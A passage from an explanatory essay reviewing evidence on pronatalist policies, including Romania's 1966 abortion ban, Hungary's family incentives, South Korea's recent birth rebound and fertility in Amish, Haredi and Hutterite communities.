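An effect may also disappear when a policy ends. A study in Stone's list found that births fell by 6% after Spain cancelled its baby bonus in 2010. The same study estimates that the bonus had originally raised births by 3%, rather than 5%. Parents had apparently responded to the money without forming a lasting habit of having larger families. The evidence from Austria is less clear. After it shortened leave to 18 months in 1996, mothers spaced their births more closely but had no fewer births within three years. But 18 months was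 still longer than the original 12, and three years is a short time to judge.

### Prices, wishes and other aims

A payment lowers the cost of having a child but doesn't necessarily change how many children people want, so couples who want no more children have little reason to respond. If young adults come to want fewer children, a government would have to keep raising the payment to hold births steady.

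There is a little evidence that policies can also work through norms. In the 1990s New Jersey randomly assigned mothers on welfare to new rules, which included job training and no extra cash for another child. Researchers who found that the programme reduced births among some black women attributed only 2.5% of the effect to the lost money. They thought that disapproval of having children on welfare mattered more. But the more rigorous comparisons between states found no reliable effect on births from such rules. Hart and colleagues also see no consistent difference between policies that openly aim to raise births and those with other purposes. They left out attempts to change norms and preferences directly, which they expect to be weak and which liberal democracies largely regard as unacceptable. Their review therefore can't show whether institutions could make people want more children.

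Governments want more than births from these policies. Childcare keeps mothers in paid work, and leave that replaces earnings gives the most money to couples who earn the most. Stone's plan is openly pronatalist, but he also wants it to encourage work and marriage. Under the plan, a family with three children would need an income of more than $75,000 to receive the full refundable credit. He acknowledges that it would give low-income families less incentive to have a third, fourth or fifth child than the credit it would replace.

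## What happened in Romania, Hungary and South Korea?

Most governments that want more births offer parents help and leave the decision to them. Romania's communist government instead banned most abortions in 1966, and the total fertility rate nearly doubled within a year. Hungary and South Korea have relied mainly on unusually large financial incentives. Hungary's fertility rate rose for about a decade before falling again, and South Korea's is now rising.

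These annual rates alone can't show whether women had more children or only had them sooner. A national policy also leaves no untreated region for comparison, so researchers have to use other countries, and their answer can depend on which ones they choose.

### Decree 770

Romania legalized abortion in 1957 but kept modern contraceptives scarce, so abortion became the main method of birth control. By the mid-1960s Romanian women had about 1.1 million abortions a year, or about four for every live birth, according to Horga, Gerdts and Potts in *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*. The total fertility rate had fallen to 1.9, and the country's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted a larger population and workforce.

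In October 1966 Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, issued Decree 770 without warning. Abortion remained legal only for older women, mothers of at least four children, victims of rape or incest, and women with serious medical problems. The government also suspended imports of contraceptives and cut domestic production to a minimum.

*Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions* (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026) describes how the state enforced these rules. Women had to undergo gynaecological examinations. Married couples paid extra income tax if they had no child within two years, unless they had a medical certificate of infertility. The security police investigated suspected abortions, and the women and medical staff involved could go to prison.

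Registered abortions fell to a twentieth of their former number within months, and the TFR rose from 1.93 in 1966 to 3.69 in 1967. Then some people obtained contraceptives illegally, many women had illegal abortions, and the TFR fell to 2.9 by 1970 and 2.2 in the early 1980s. It rose to about 2.3 after the government tightened the rules again in the mid-1980s.

### Larger families or earlier births?

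Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, distrust the jump in Romania's TFR as a guide to family size, because a woman who had an unplanned baby in 1968 could still end up with the number of children she wanted by avoiding a later pregnancy. Their test, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?*, compares Romania with Bulgaria, which was also communist and had a similar TFR both before the decree and after its repeal. While the decree was in force, Romania's TFR rose sharply relative to Bulgaria's, but its completed cohort fertility showed no sizable, lasting rise. Romanian women already had larger families than Bulgarian women at the start of the data, and the gap did not keep growing.

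In *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil*, Stone (2026) objects that this test relies on a single comparison country, takes its period and cohort figures from different sources, and does not account for how many of each woman's fertile years the policy covered. A woman who was 43 in 1967 had few fertile years left, while a girl of 16 had nearly all of hers ahead.

Stone weights each cohort by its exposure to the restrictions and compares Romania with several nearby countries. The most exposed Romanian women had more children than women in any of those countries, and the difference shrank among later cohorts with less exposure. The timing doesn't match perfectly, because completed fertility began to rise among women who were already older when the decree took effect. Stone suggests some of them had thought their families were complete, then had another child when they lost access to abortion.

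*The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility* (Pop-Eleches, 2009) also found a large effect. It used census data to compare women born around 1930, who were in their late thirties when the ban began, with women born around 1950, who spent nearly all their fertile years under it. The younger women had about 0.4 more children on average. After allowing for the trend in Hungary, where birth control remained available, the difference was about 0.5 children, or 25%. Family sizes among ethnic Hungarians in Romania followed the same trend as those in Hungary for women born before 1930 but diverged for those born later, so cultural differences between Romanians and Hungarians are unlikely to explain the result.

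Sobotka, Matysiak and Brzozowska (2019), in *Policy responses to low fertility*, report a smaller rise, from 2.29 children per woman among those born in 1930 to 2.46 among those born in 1946. But family size had been falling quickly among earlier cohorts. If it would have kept falling without the decree, the policy's effect was larger than 0.17 children per woman.

Comparisons with neighbouring countries may understate the effect too, because other communist governments were also trying to raise births. Bulgaria taxed people who stayed single, and Czechoslovakia lent money to newlyweds and wrote off part of the debt when they had children. Sobotka and colleagues estimate that policies of this kind added between 0.10 and 0.25 births per woman in East Germany and the Czech part of Czechoslovakia. If Bulgaria's measures had even a small effect, its birth rate doesn't show exactly what would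 have happened in Romania without any policy.

Decree 770 therefore probably raised completed family size by a few tenths of a child, far less than the 1967 jump of 1.76 in the TFR. Geruso and Spears are right that the annual figures greatly exaggerated the change, but their single comparison is weak evidence that family size didn't change at all.

### Coercion or cash?

The Romanian government also increased child benefits and taxed childless people, and Stone thinks these incentives caused part of the rise in births. He compares first, second and later births, because the abortion rules and the incentives changed at different numbers of children. Between 1966 and 1970, the birth rate rose by 4% for first children, 54% for second, 165% for third, 208% for fourth and 53% for fifth.

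Stone's best evidence is the 53% rise in fifth births. He attributes it to money because mothers of four could still have legal abortions. But contraceptives were scarce for these women too. Many more women also had a fourth child in those years, so more could go on to have a fifth.

Stone's estimate for fourth births is probably too high. He argues that the same abortion rules applied to third and fourth births but fourth births brought much larger benefits, and concludes that cash raised fourth births by about 40%. He seems to get this figure by subtracting the 165% rise in third births from the 208% rise in fourth births. If both rates had started at 100, they would have reached 265 and 308, and 308 is only 16% more than 265.

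The two researchers also disagree about how large the incentives were. Pop-Eleches describes a grant of about one month's wages after a birth and an extra $3 a month in child allowance, and doubts that such small sums had much effect. Stone calculates that the financial return to having a child rose from about 2% to 7% of GDP per head. His figure includes taxes as well as benefits, which may explain part of the disagreement.

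The drop in births after the repeal suggests that access to birth control mattered more. Ceaușescu's government fell in December 1989, and its successor legalized abortion within days. Births dropped by about 30% in July 1990, roughly six months later. A drop caused by abortion should have come then, because women up to three months pregnant in December could now end their pregnancies. Economic hardship was spreading too, but it was unlikely to cut births by nearly a third in a single month. In neighbouring Moldova, where abortion had been legal throughout, the decline was smaller.

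Stone says the new government abolished almost the whole system of family subsidies at about the same time, but Pop-Eleches cites a World Bank report that found no major reform of maternity and child benefits in the first three years. If the World Bank was right, the loss of subsidies can't explain the sudden fall.

### The human cost

Maternal mortality in Romania rose from 85 deaths per 100,000 live births in 1965 to 169 in 1989. Unsafe abortion caused the whole increase, since deaths from other complications of pregnancy and childbirth fell over the same period. By the late 1980s the rate was ten times as high as in any other European country. Benson, Andersen and Samandari (2011) report in *Reductions in abortion-related mortality following policy reform* that complications of abortion caused 87% of maternal deaths in 1989. A year after Romania repealed its abortion ban, abortion deaths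 had fallen from 148 to 58 per 100,000 births, and overall maternal mortality had halved.

Many parents could not look after the children they had been forced to have. Köksal and colleagues cite unofficial estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 children were abandoned or placed in institutions. The orphanages were dirty and badly understaffed, and many of the children developed disabilities or infectious diseases. Stone adds that the state encouraged parents to give up their children because it believed orphanages would raise ideal communist citizens.

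Stone calls the forced examinations and other abuses evil, and argues that people who oppose such policies need not claim that the policies failed. A government could raise fertility with such a decree and still do far more harm than good.

The ban most burdened women with little education, who had fewer ways to get around it. Between 1988–89 and 1991–92, fertility fell from 3.22 to 2.10 among women who had only attended primary school and from 1.41 to 1.02 among university-educated women.

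The decree changed what women did much more than what they wanted. In a 1975 survey, Romanians wanted 2.22 children on average, well below the TFR of the decree's early years. In 1990, when women could choose again, they had about 914,000 registered abortions and 315,000 births. The TFR fell from 2.2 in 1989 to 1.4 by 1993, although the economic crisis contributed to the later part of the decline. Stone concludes that pronatalist policies work only while they remain in place, and thinks they need at least 20 years.

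The historians Dumanescu and Bolovan judge the policy a failure even on its own terms, because by the end of communism fertility had returned almost to its pre-1966 level and pattern. But this shows failure only if fertility would otherwise have stayed the same. If it would have kept falling, the policy did have an effect, because it kept fertility near its old level.

The decree may even have discouraged family life in the next generation. Köksal and colleagues compared people born just before and just after it took effect. Women born after it left home later, married later and were less likely to marry at all, especially if their parents were poor. One likely reason is that Romanian women usually married men about three years older, so women from the huge cohorts of the late 1960s were looking for husbands among the much smaller cohorts born before the decree.

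### Hungary's programme

Viktor Orbán returned to power in Hungary in 2010 and later adopted the goal of raising fertility to 2.1 by 2030. AEI's *Hungary's Fertility Outcomes Highlight Pro-Natal Policy Limitations* (2025) lists the main measures:

- interest-free "baby-expecting" loans, which the state wrote off if couples had enough children
- income tax relief for mothers
- housing support for married couples

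Hungary's government put its spending on families at about 5% of GDP. OSW's *Hungary's ongoing demographic decline* gives an OECD figure of 3.1% for 2019 and suggests that the government counted differently. Hungary was among the biggest spenders in Europe by either measure. Three-quarters of the money went to cash and tax relief, and the rest to services such as nurseries.

Hungary's TFR rose from 1.25 in 2010 to 1.59 in 2021. At a summit in Budapest in 2023, the country's president, Katalin Novák, presented this as proof that the policies had worked, and Italy's prime minister promised to copy them. But fertility was already falling again. *Births Fall 3.5% in Hungary as Natural Population Decline Slows* (Gaál, 2026) reports an estimated TFR of 1.31 for the first ten months of 2025 and 1.29 for the same months of 2026. Births in October 2026 were 3.5% lower than a year earlier, and marriages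 were 17% lower.

### The tempo formula

The rise in Hungary's TFR before 2021 may have had little to do with family size. *Evaluating pronatalist policies with TFR brings misleading conclusions* (Lutz, Sobotka and Zeman, 2024) attributes most of it to a change in the timing of births. The age at which Hungarian women became mothers rose quickly in the 2000s, which lowered the TFR. When that age began rising more slowly in the 2010s, the TFR recovered.

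The demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed a simple way to adjust for this in 1998:

$$\text{observed TFR} = \text{underlying level} \times (1 - r)$$

Here $r$ is the number of years by which the mean age at birth rises in one year. If $r$ is 0.26, women wait about a quarter of a year longer each year, so they postpone about a quarter of the births that would have taken place this year. If the mean age stops rising, $r$ is zero and the TFR returns to the underlying level.

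In Hungary, the mean age at first birth rose from 25.1 in 2000 to 27.7 in 2010, or 0.26 years per year. It then rose to only 28.4 by 2020, or 0.07 years per year. The table shows what the TFR would have been if the underlying level had stayed at 1.6.

| Period | Yearly rise in mean age | Calculation | Expected TFR | Actual TFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 0.26 | 1.6 × 0.74 | 1.18 | 1.25 in 2010 |
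| 2010–2020 | 0.07 | 1.6 × 0.93 | 1.49 | 1.59 in 2021 |

Slower postponement alone would have raised the TFR by 0.31, and the actual rise was 0.34. The calculation is approximate because it uses average changes over whole decades and applies the age at first birth to all births, whereas demographers usually adjust separately for first, second and later children. Lutz and colleagues also used a more robust measure, which accounts for how many children women already have. That measure stayed between about 1.5 and 1.6 from 2010 to 2020.

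They add that completed fertility was still falling among women born in the 1960s and 1970s. This is weaker evidence about Orbán's programme, because a woman born in 1970 was already 40 when he returned to power. The cohorts the programme could have influenced most are still having children.

By the same formula, the recent decline to a TFR of 1.29 would be consistent with an unchanged underlying level of 1.6 only if the mean age at birth were rising by about 0.19 years per year, nearly three times as fast as in the 2010s. If it is rising more slowly, women are probably on course to have fewer children, as well as having them later.

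### Would fertility have been lower without it?

Hungarian fertility might have been even lower without the programme, as AEI's commentary accepts, so a flat underlying level could still count as a success. But Lutz and colleagues compared seven countries in central and eastern Europe and found that the adjusted measure was about the same in 2016–2021 as in 2000 in five of them, and considerably lower only in Hungary and Poland. Hungary's decline came mostly before the programme, so this doesn't prove that the programme had no effect, but the comparison gives no sign of an unusual recovery.

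Another defence is that Hungary had about 90,000 births in 2010 and 92,000 in 2020, even though emigration and ageing had reduced the number of women who could have children. OSW takes a similar comparison between 2011 and 2022 as a sign that women were having larger families. However, births per woman would also rise for a while if the trend towards later childbearing slowed, even with no change in family size.

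The policies may have caused some of that slowdown. Lutz and colleagues say that economic recovery and new family policies often reduce the postponement of births, and Hungary had both after its debt crisis. But earlier births alone do not bring a country much closer to replacement-level fertility.

Fertility has fallen since 2021 without major cuts to the programme, and OSW blames economic conditions. Inflation averaged 14% in 2022, which reduced the real value of benefits and made housing loans harder to afford. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the policies could not protect fertility from an ordinary economic shock. In 2023, Hungary's TFR of 1.51 was still above those of Poland (1.16), Czechia (1.45) and Slovakia (1.49). That gives the programme's defenders some support, though differences in TFR can reflect the timing of births as well as family size.

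Marriages followed a similar path, rising from about 35,000 in 2010 to more than 72,000 in 2021, then falling to about 50,000 in 2024. Many Hungarian couples had been living together unmarried, and new benefits gave them a practical reason to marry. Once most of the couples who wanted the benefits had married, few were left to sustain the boom.

### The government's own aims

The government always had aims besides raising the number of births. Orbán presented more births as an alternative to immigration, saying that Hungary needed "Hungarian children" and not migrants. The programme rewarded people in work and helped the middle class most, while poorer families, including many Roma, benefited much less. Women with several children could get a lifetime exemption from income tax, but they had to earn an income to benefit from it, which can make it harder to have another child. Meanwhile, employers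 were short of workers, and the government used immigration to fill jobs even though it opposed immigration in principle. The number of foreign residents from Asia rose from 65,000 in 2023 to 92,000 in 2024.

The loans also created a problem for couples who promised to have children and then did not. El Mostrador's *Qué resultados dio uno de los experimentos más ambiciosos del mundo* (2026) reports that thousands of families now face debts and penalties. Some people change their minds, separate or cannot conceive, so an incentive that depends on a future birth can punish them for things they don't control.

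By June 2026 the Tisza party had replaced Orbán's government. Portfolio's *A magyar családpolitika új iránya* (2026) expected Tisza to adjust family policy, partly by raising benefits that don't depend on having a job, but not to change its direction completely. *Mentőövet kapnak a bajba jutott babavárósok, több könnyítést is bejelentett a kormány* (Balogh Borsa, 2026) reports that in October the new government announced relief for about 25,000 families struggling with baby loans. The programme has therefore survived the change of government in some form, but fertility had stopped rising years before.

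### South Korea's rebound

South Korea started with a much lower TFR, which fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, although the government had set a target of 1.5 for 2020. It rose to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025. According to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026), the rate reached 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026. The country had 218,896 births in the first nine months of that year, 14.3% more than in the same months of 2025.

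A change in the number of births can come from the number of women, the share of them who are married, or how often married and unmarried women give birth. Lee (2026), in *Demographic Decomposition of the Recent Rebound in Live Births and Its Implications*, separates these causes for the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs (KIHASA). For each age group, the number of births is

$$B = W\,[\,m f_m + (1-m) f_n\,]$$

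where $W$ is the number of women, $m$ is the share who are married, and $f_m$ and $f_n$ are the birth rates of married and unmarried women. When several of these change at once, Lee's method divides the change in births between them roughly in proportion to how much each has changed. The table shows the results for women aged 25 to 44 in 2024, when they had 8,499 more births than in 2023.

| Cause | Change in births |
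|---|---|
| More women aged 30–34 | +2,224 |
| Changes in the number of women at other ages | −2,818 |
| Smaller share of women married | −8,532 |
| Higher birth rates among married women in their thirties | +14,465 |
| Higher birth rates among unmarried women | +2,679 |
| Other changes | +481 |
| **Total** | **+8,499** |

Changes in the number of women aged 25 to 44 had a slightly negative effect on births during the rebound. Many reports attribute the rebound partly to the "echo boomers", the relatively large generation born between 1991 and 1995, who have reached the ages when Koreans usually have children. They did add births, but the decline in other age groups outweighed this.

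A larger cohort also does little to the TFR. When demographers use five-year age groups, they calculate it as

$$\mathrm{TFR} = 5 \sum_a f_a$$

where $f_a$ is the number of births per woman per year in age group $a$. If there are 10% more women aged 30 to 34 and they give birth at the same rate as before, they have 10% more babies, but $f_a$ and the TFR don't change. In 2025, the annual rate rose by 0.6 births per 1,000 women aged 25 to 29, 2.9 among those aged 30 to 34, and 6.0 among those aged 35 to 39. Adding these and multiplying by five gives 47.5 per 1,000, or about 0.05 children per woman, which matches the rise in the TFR from 0.75 to 0.80. The rebound is therefore a real increase in birth rates, mostly among women in their thirties.

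### Marriage and timing

Marriage is central to births in South Korea, where only 5.8% of babies in 2024 had unmarried parents. The marriage figure in Lee's table is negative, even though weddings had been increasing since 2022, because $m$ measures everyone who is currently married, not new weddings. That measure kept falling because younger generations have married later and less often than the women they are replacing in each age group.

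New weddings probably still contributed to the rebound by raising the birth rate among married women. Couples often have their first child within a few years of marrying, so this rate rises when newlyweds make up a larger share of married couples. Lee attributes much of the increase in first births to couples who had put off marriage during the COVID-19 pandemic. The large gain in marital fertility therefore doesn't show that married couples want more children than before. Second births also increased, and Lee believes this was mainly among families who were better placed to raise children.

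In 2023, by contrast, births fell by 11,249 because a smaller share of women aged 25 to 34 were married, and by another 4,737 because birth rates fell among married women in their thirties. Part of the later growth is therefore a recovery from an unusually bad year. The data needed to separate the effects of marriage and marital fertility in 2025 are not yet available, so Lee can only say that most of that year's increase came from higher birth rates rather than population change.

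Births are likely to keep rising for a while. The number of women aged 30 to 34 should grow until at least 2030, and marriages usually affect births about two years later. But women are still marrying and having their first child at older ages, and more married couples have no children. Lee thinks it is too early to call the rebound a lasting change.

The most recent marriage figures are hard to interpret. In September 2026 there were 11.7% fewer marriages than a year earlier, the second monthly fall in a row. The statistics ministry gave two reasons for couples to delay registering their marriages: the Chuseok holiday, and a government announcement that newlyweds would receive financial support from 2027. If the ministry is right, this is another tempo effect, in marriages instead of births, and marriages should rebound when the payments begin. The rebound will look like a policy success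 even if no additional couples marry.

### Did Korean policy cause the rise?

South Korean parents receive two million won (about $1,400) when a child is born and one million won a month during its first year. The government also offers cheap housing loans, longer parental leave and subsidized fertility treatment, and some companies give employees large bonuses for having children.

In *South Korea welcomes rare baby bump as population shrinks*, Walsh and Shin (2026) interviewed two academics at Seoul National University who disagree about how much these policies have increased births. The economist Hong Sok-chul calls them "quite effective" because they lower the cost of marriage and children without trying to force anyone. The demographer Lee Sang-lim thinks it is very difficult to credit the latest measures with the increase, since several began only in early 2024, less than nine months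 before it became apparent. He thinks marriages and births delayed by the pandemic were the main cause, though more than a decade of earlier policies may have helped.

The objection about timing is strong for 2024. KIHASA dates the first year-on-year increase in births to April, and babies born that month were conceived in the summer of 2023. The objection is much weaker for 2025 and 2026, when births grew faster, and new payments could have contributed to that part of the rise. But the pandemic backlog, the echo boomers and the payments overlap, and nobody has yet compared similar couples with and without the payments.

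Parents also disagree. One mother told Walsh and Shin that government vouchers had greatly eased the cost of having her daughter. Another said the support made little difference compared with tutoring fees, bullying in schools and the risk of losing jobs to AI. She and her husband had a child because they believed it would make them happy.

Attitudes may be changing more widely. The statistics ministry reports more positive views of having children, and Lee Sang-lim agrees that people born in the 1990s seem more family-oriented. If so, the rebound could last longer than one that depends on money or delayed weddings. But Lee warns that births could fall rapidly once this generation passes its main childbearing years. Completed fertility will show whether the echo boomers had more children or just had them in the same few years, but the oldest won't turn 45 until 2036.

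## How do some religious communities keep fertility high?

Some religious communities shape how many children their members want, while payments and abortion bans have little effect on desired family size. The Old Order Amish, the Hutterites and Israel's Haredi Jews use modern medicine and trade with the rich societies around them, yet they have much larger families than their neighbours.

The Amish and Hutterites are Anabaptists, members of a Christian movement that began in sixteenth-century Europe. Amish families own their homes and businesses, travel by horse and buggy, and restrict phone use. Hutterites hold property in common and live in rural colonies, mostly in western Canada and the northern United States. Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, live mainly in towns and cities, follow the authority of rabbis and expect men to devote years to studying the Torah.

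### Fertility and retention

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish live in North America, 32% more than in 2017. Almost all of this growth comes from births, since very few outsiders join. In *Amish fertility in the United States*, Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025) measured Amish fertility using a large government survey, in which they identified probable Amish by their Pennsylvania Dutch language, lack of a phone and life on a farm. They also used 71 directories compiled by Amish communities, covering 54,731 households. Both sources gave a total fertility rate of just over six children per woman. Fertility has shown no clear overall trend since 2000, because it recently fell among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers as a whole but rose among speakers of Germanic languages who had no phone.

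The Haredi figures depend on how researchers identify Haredim in official records. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) counts 1.31 million Haredim and puts their fertility at 6.2 children per woman in 2023, down from a peak of 7.3 in 2003. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) counts 1.45 million and reports a fall from 7.5 in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023. Other Jewish women in Israel have 2.2 or 2.3 children by these estimates, which is also high for a rich country.

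Hutterite fertility has fallen much further. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports 58,392 Hutterites in 544 colonies and is the source for the history in the table below.

| Group | Births per woman | Earlier level | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | Just over 6 | 6 to 8 per family over the past century | 85% or more |
| Haredim | 6.2 in 2023 | 7.3 in 2003 | About 86% |
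| Hutterites | 4.8 in 1990 | More than 10 until the mid-twentieth century | 98% into the 1970s, lower now |

Retention matters because children who leave will probably not raise their own children in the community. But at 6.2 births per woman, the Haredim would need to keep only about a third of their children to replace themselves ($2.1 / 6.2 \approx 0.34$).

Regev and Miletzky's estimates imply that Haredi fertility rose by half in the five decades after 1955, when women had an average of 4.8 children. In the Litvak stream, which puts particular emphasis on Torah study, it doubled from 3.7 to 7.4. The fertility of other Israeli Jews was about the same in 1955 as it is now. The early estimates are probably less certain, because the method relies partly on recent school records. Still, they suggest that a community in a modern economy can raise its fertility, not just maintain it. Genes could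 hardly have changed enough in two generations to explain the rise.

### How the communities do it

Both the Amish and the Haredim cite the command in Genesis to "be fruitful and multiply". They also organize education, marriage and work around it, because the command alone would not have much effect if members spent their twenties preparing for careers that left little time for children.

Separate schooling and limits on media help some religious communities keep fertility high. Amish children normally finish school after eighth grade, at about 14. Most Haredi children attend schools run by their own community, and only 16% of Haredi boys take any of the matriculation exams that Israeli universities require. Children in both communities spend less time with outsiders and have fewer routes into long professional training. Limits on media also leave fewer ways for a preference for small families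 to spread. The strictest Amish own no phones, while more lenient churches allow simple mobile phones.

People in these communities marry early. Cahaner and Malach report an average age at first marriage of about 22 for Haredi women and 23 for men. Only 9% of Haredim aged 25 to 29 are single, compared with 64% of other Israeli Jews. Among the Amish, no more than 2% of births are outside marriage, versus about 35% among American women in general.

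Early marriage accounts for a good part of the difference in family size. Stone and colleagues calculate that a woman who had the birth rates of married women at every age would have 4.1 children in the United States and between 7.1 and 8.4 in the broader Amish samples, about twice as many. The ordinary TFR, which includes unmarried women, is about three times as high among the Amish.

Parents also gain status. In *Neighbors' social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, Shetler and Anderson (2025) describe marriage and the birth of a first child as rites of passage that bring prestige. Single and childless people have no equivalent way to earn it. To become a church leader, a man must have an orderly family, which in practice means a wife and several children. Prestige bias therefore favours births, because the people others admire and copy have large families. Haredi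 men gain respect through religious study, which they can continue after marriage in institutions for married scholars, so it does not compete with starting a family as long medical training might.

Relatives and neighbours help couples support large families. *The Cultivation of the Soil as a Moral Directive* (Ericksen, Ericksen and Hostetler, 1980) argued that Amish culture survived largely because parents could set their children up on farms. Haredi parents often help young couples buy an apartment, and community funds offer interest-free loans. Hutterites share property and meals, and older girls look after younger children while their mothers work.

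Finally, leaving these communities is hard. Amish churches may shun former members, although practice varies widely. A man who leaves a Haredi community may have to make up years of missed schooling before he can enter a profession. A Hutterite who leaves gives up a home and livelihood that belong to the colony.

Paid work for women is partly compatible with this system. The share of Haredi women with jobs rose from just over half in 2002 to 81% in 2025. Their fertility fell by about one child per woman over roughly the same period, but remained almost three times that of other Israeli Jewish women.

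### Where births have fallen

Hutterites strictly avoided birth control until at least the middle of the twentieth century, and they kept detailed family records. As *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* explains, researchers studied these records in the 1950s and 1960s, and the Hutterites became their model of "natural fertility", which means that couples do not change their behaviour according to how many children they already have. A standard way to detect such changes, devised by Ansley Coale and James Trussell, compares a population's marital birth rate at each age, $r(a)$, with a natural pattern, $n(a)$:

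$$r(a) = M\,n(a)\,e^{m\,v(a)}$$

Here $M$ sets the overall level and $v(a)$ becomes more negative with age. If $m$ is 0, births decline with age only as fast as expected from biology. If $m$ is 1, women in their late thirties have about a third of the births expected from the natural pattern, because many couples have decided to stop having children.

Hutterite families apparently began to shrink with women born in the early 1930s. In *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population*, Sato et al. (1994) used a church book to follow women born between 1901 and 1965 in one of the three main Hutterite groups. Family size fell sharply, mainly because married women had fewer births after 30, though Sato et al. did not know why. Women were also already marrying later, but that couldn't explain the sharp drop.

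Steven Nolt, whose research centre carried out the Hutterite census, suggests that housing may partly explain the Hutterites' lower fertility. Colonies now build to a fairly standard plan, so parents can't simply add a room as an Amish family could. Another possible cause is the expense of starting a new colony, which Hutterites usually do when an existing one approaches 150 people. But smaller families also reduce the need for new colonies, so slow colony growth may be a result of lower fertility as well as a cause.

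People can stay in an isolated religious community and still start having smaller families. Hutterite retention was 98% as late as the 1970s, but fertility had halved by 1990. This decline is a problem for Richerson and Boyd, whose book appeared 14 years later. In a passage quoted in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, they write that the Amish and Hutterites have not gone through the demographic transition because Anabaptist customs block the cultural processes that lower fertility elsewhere.

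Hutterite population growth has slowed accordingly. Anabaptist World gives a range of 47,092 to 55,352 for the Hutterite population in 2009, which implies growth of 0.4% to 1.4% a year from then to 2024. The Amish population has recently grown by about 3% a year.

Among the Amish, fertility has fallen mainly in the less strict churches. Shetler and Anderson studied 5,706 households in and around Holmes County, Ohio. In lenient churches, women born in the 1950s had about 9% fewer children than those born before 1940, and women born in the 1960s had 16% fewer. The stricter churches had no significant decline, although their sample was much smaller. Stone and colleagues found some signs of birth control among the Amish in general but essentially none among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers who lived on farms without phones.

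Most families now depend less on farmland, but the norm of having many children has survived. About 85% of household heads in Holmes County work outside farming, many as carpenters or builders. Farming households there have about 20% more children than otherwise similar households, so Ericksen and colleagues were right that farming is associated with large families. But fertility has fallen much less than the move away from farming might suggest.

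Haredi fertility also varies widely. It is 7.0 children per woman among Hasidic Jews, whose communities are led by a rebbe, but 5.3 among Sephardic Haredim, who have North African and Middle Eastern roots. In the Haredi city of Elad, it fell from 8.5 in 2002 to 5.2 in 2023. Haredi women in Tel Aviv, where the community is more integrated into ordinary jobs and education, have an average of 3.4 children.

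Regev and Miletzky suggest several causes for the general decline, including cuts to child allowances, expensive housing and more demanding jobs for women. The share of Haredim aged 18 to 24 who are married also fell, from 46% in 2014 to about a third in 2024. Internet use is less likely to have started the decline, since fertility began falling in 2003 and only 28% of Haredim used the internet even in 2008. Internet use had reached 69% by 2025, but fertility was stable between 2020 and 2023.

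### Religious upbringing in the Soviet Baltic

If allowance cuts did lower Haredi fertility, religious norms and money may work together. A Soviet reform offers a better test of this idea. In 1982 the Soviet republics of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania introduced a payment at birth, 18 months of job protection, and a monthly benefit worth a quarter of the average woman's wage until the child's first birthday. In *How religion mediates the fertility response to maternity benefits*, Brainerd and Malkova (2026) used difference-in-differences to compare births there with births in similar eastern European countries. They then compared women raised in religious households with women who were not.

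Their summary for a general audience, *How religion shapes fertility responses to pronatalist policies* (2025), reports that the benefits raised the likelihood of having a child by 24% among women aged 18 to 33 from religious homes but had no effect on women from other homes.

Religious people usually differ from others in schooling, work and income, which makes the two groups difficult to compare. Soviet rule had removed many of these differences by suppressing religion and giving women similar education and jobs. The women also didn't live in an enclave and had grown up under the same state as everyone else, so isolation is unlikely to explain why only some of them responded.

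It is less clear what a religious upbringing passed on. Families who kept their faith under an officially atheist government may also have been unusually close, and grandparents may have helped more with children. Because the estimate covers women only up to age 33, some of the additional births may have been ones that would otherwise have come later. But the result fits a simple explanation, that women from religious homes more often wanted another child and the benefits made it affordable.

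### The Patriarch's godchildren

In October 2007 Ilia II, the head of the Georgian Orthodox Church, offered to baptize every third or later child born to a married Orthodox couple and become the child's godfather. Almost 90% of Georgians belong to his church, and he was widely trusted. He was trying to make large families prestigious across the country.

After years of little change, births then rose from about 49,000 in 2007 to 57,000 in 2008 and 63,000 in 2009, according to ISET Economist Blog's *Did the Patriarch Cause a Baby Boom in Georgia?* (2014). Lyman Stone credited the Patriarch with the rise in the Institute for Family Studies' *In Georgia, a Religiously-Inspired Baby Boom?*. According to a summary in MercatorNet's *An Orthodox nation's religiously inspired baby boom*, his best evidence is that third births nearly doubled between 2007 and 2010, and that the whole rise was among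 married couples. Births fell among unmarried women, who were not eligible for the offer.

However, the increase came a little too early. A child conceived after the announcement could not have been born before July 2008. If new conceptions caused all of that year's increase, there must have been about 1,300 extra births a month in the second half of 2008, compared with about 1,200 a month in 2009. New conceptions therefore probably don't explain all of the early rise. Some women who were already pregnant may have decided against an abortion, perhaps because of the offer, or births may have been rising anyway.

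The number of godchildren also limits how much the offer could have raised births directly. The Catholic Herald calculates that the Patriarch's baptisms covered about 5.8% of Georgian births over ten years, or a third of births in families that already had two children. Even if none of these children would have been born without the offer, it would have raised total births by only about 6%. Yet births rose by 28% in two years and were still about 16% above their 2007 level in 2016. If the Patriarch caused most of that increase, he must have influenced many parents who never brought him a child to baptize.

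Money may also have encouraged births. Tsotniashvili reported in *Patriarch blesses more children in effort to increase Georgian fecundity* (2008) that the Patriarch had also promised financial aid for third children until they turned 18. State payments for third and fourth children came several years later, too late to explain the first jump. Georgia's president gave the Patriarch much of the credit for a birth rate that was 25% higher in 2010 than in 2005 (The Moscow Times, 2012), but that comparison starts two years before the offer. The offer probably had some effect, given the pattern of third births, but the size of the effect is uncertain and the evidence comes from only one country.

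### Belief, isolation and who stays

High fertility in a religious group could partly reflect who remains in it. If people who want small families leave, average fertility among those who stay will rise even if the community doesn't change how many children anyone wants.

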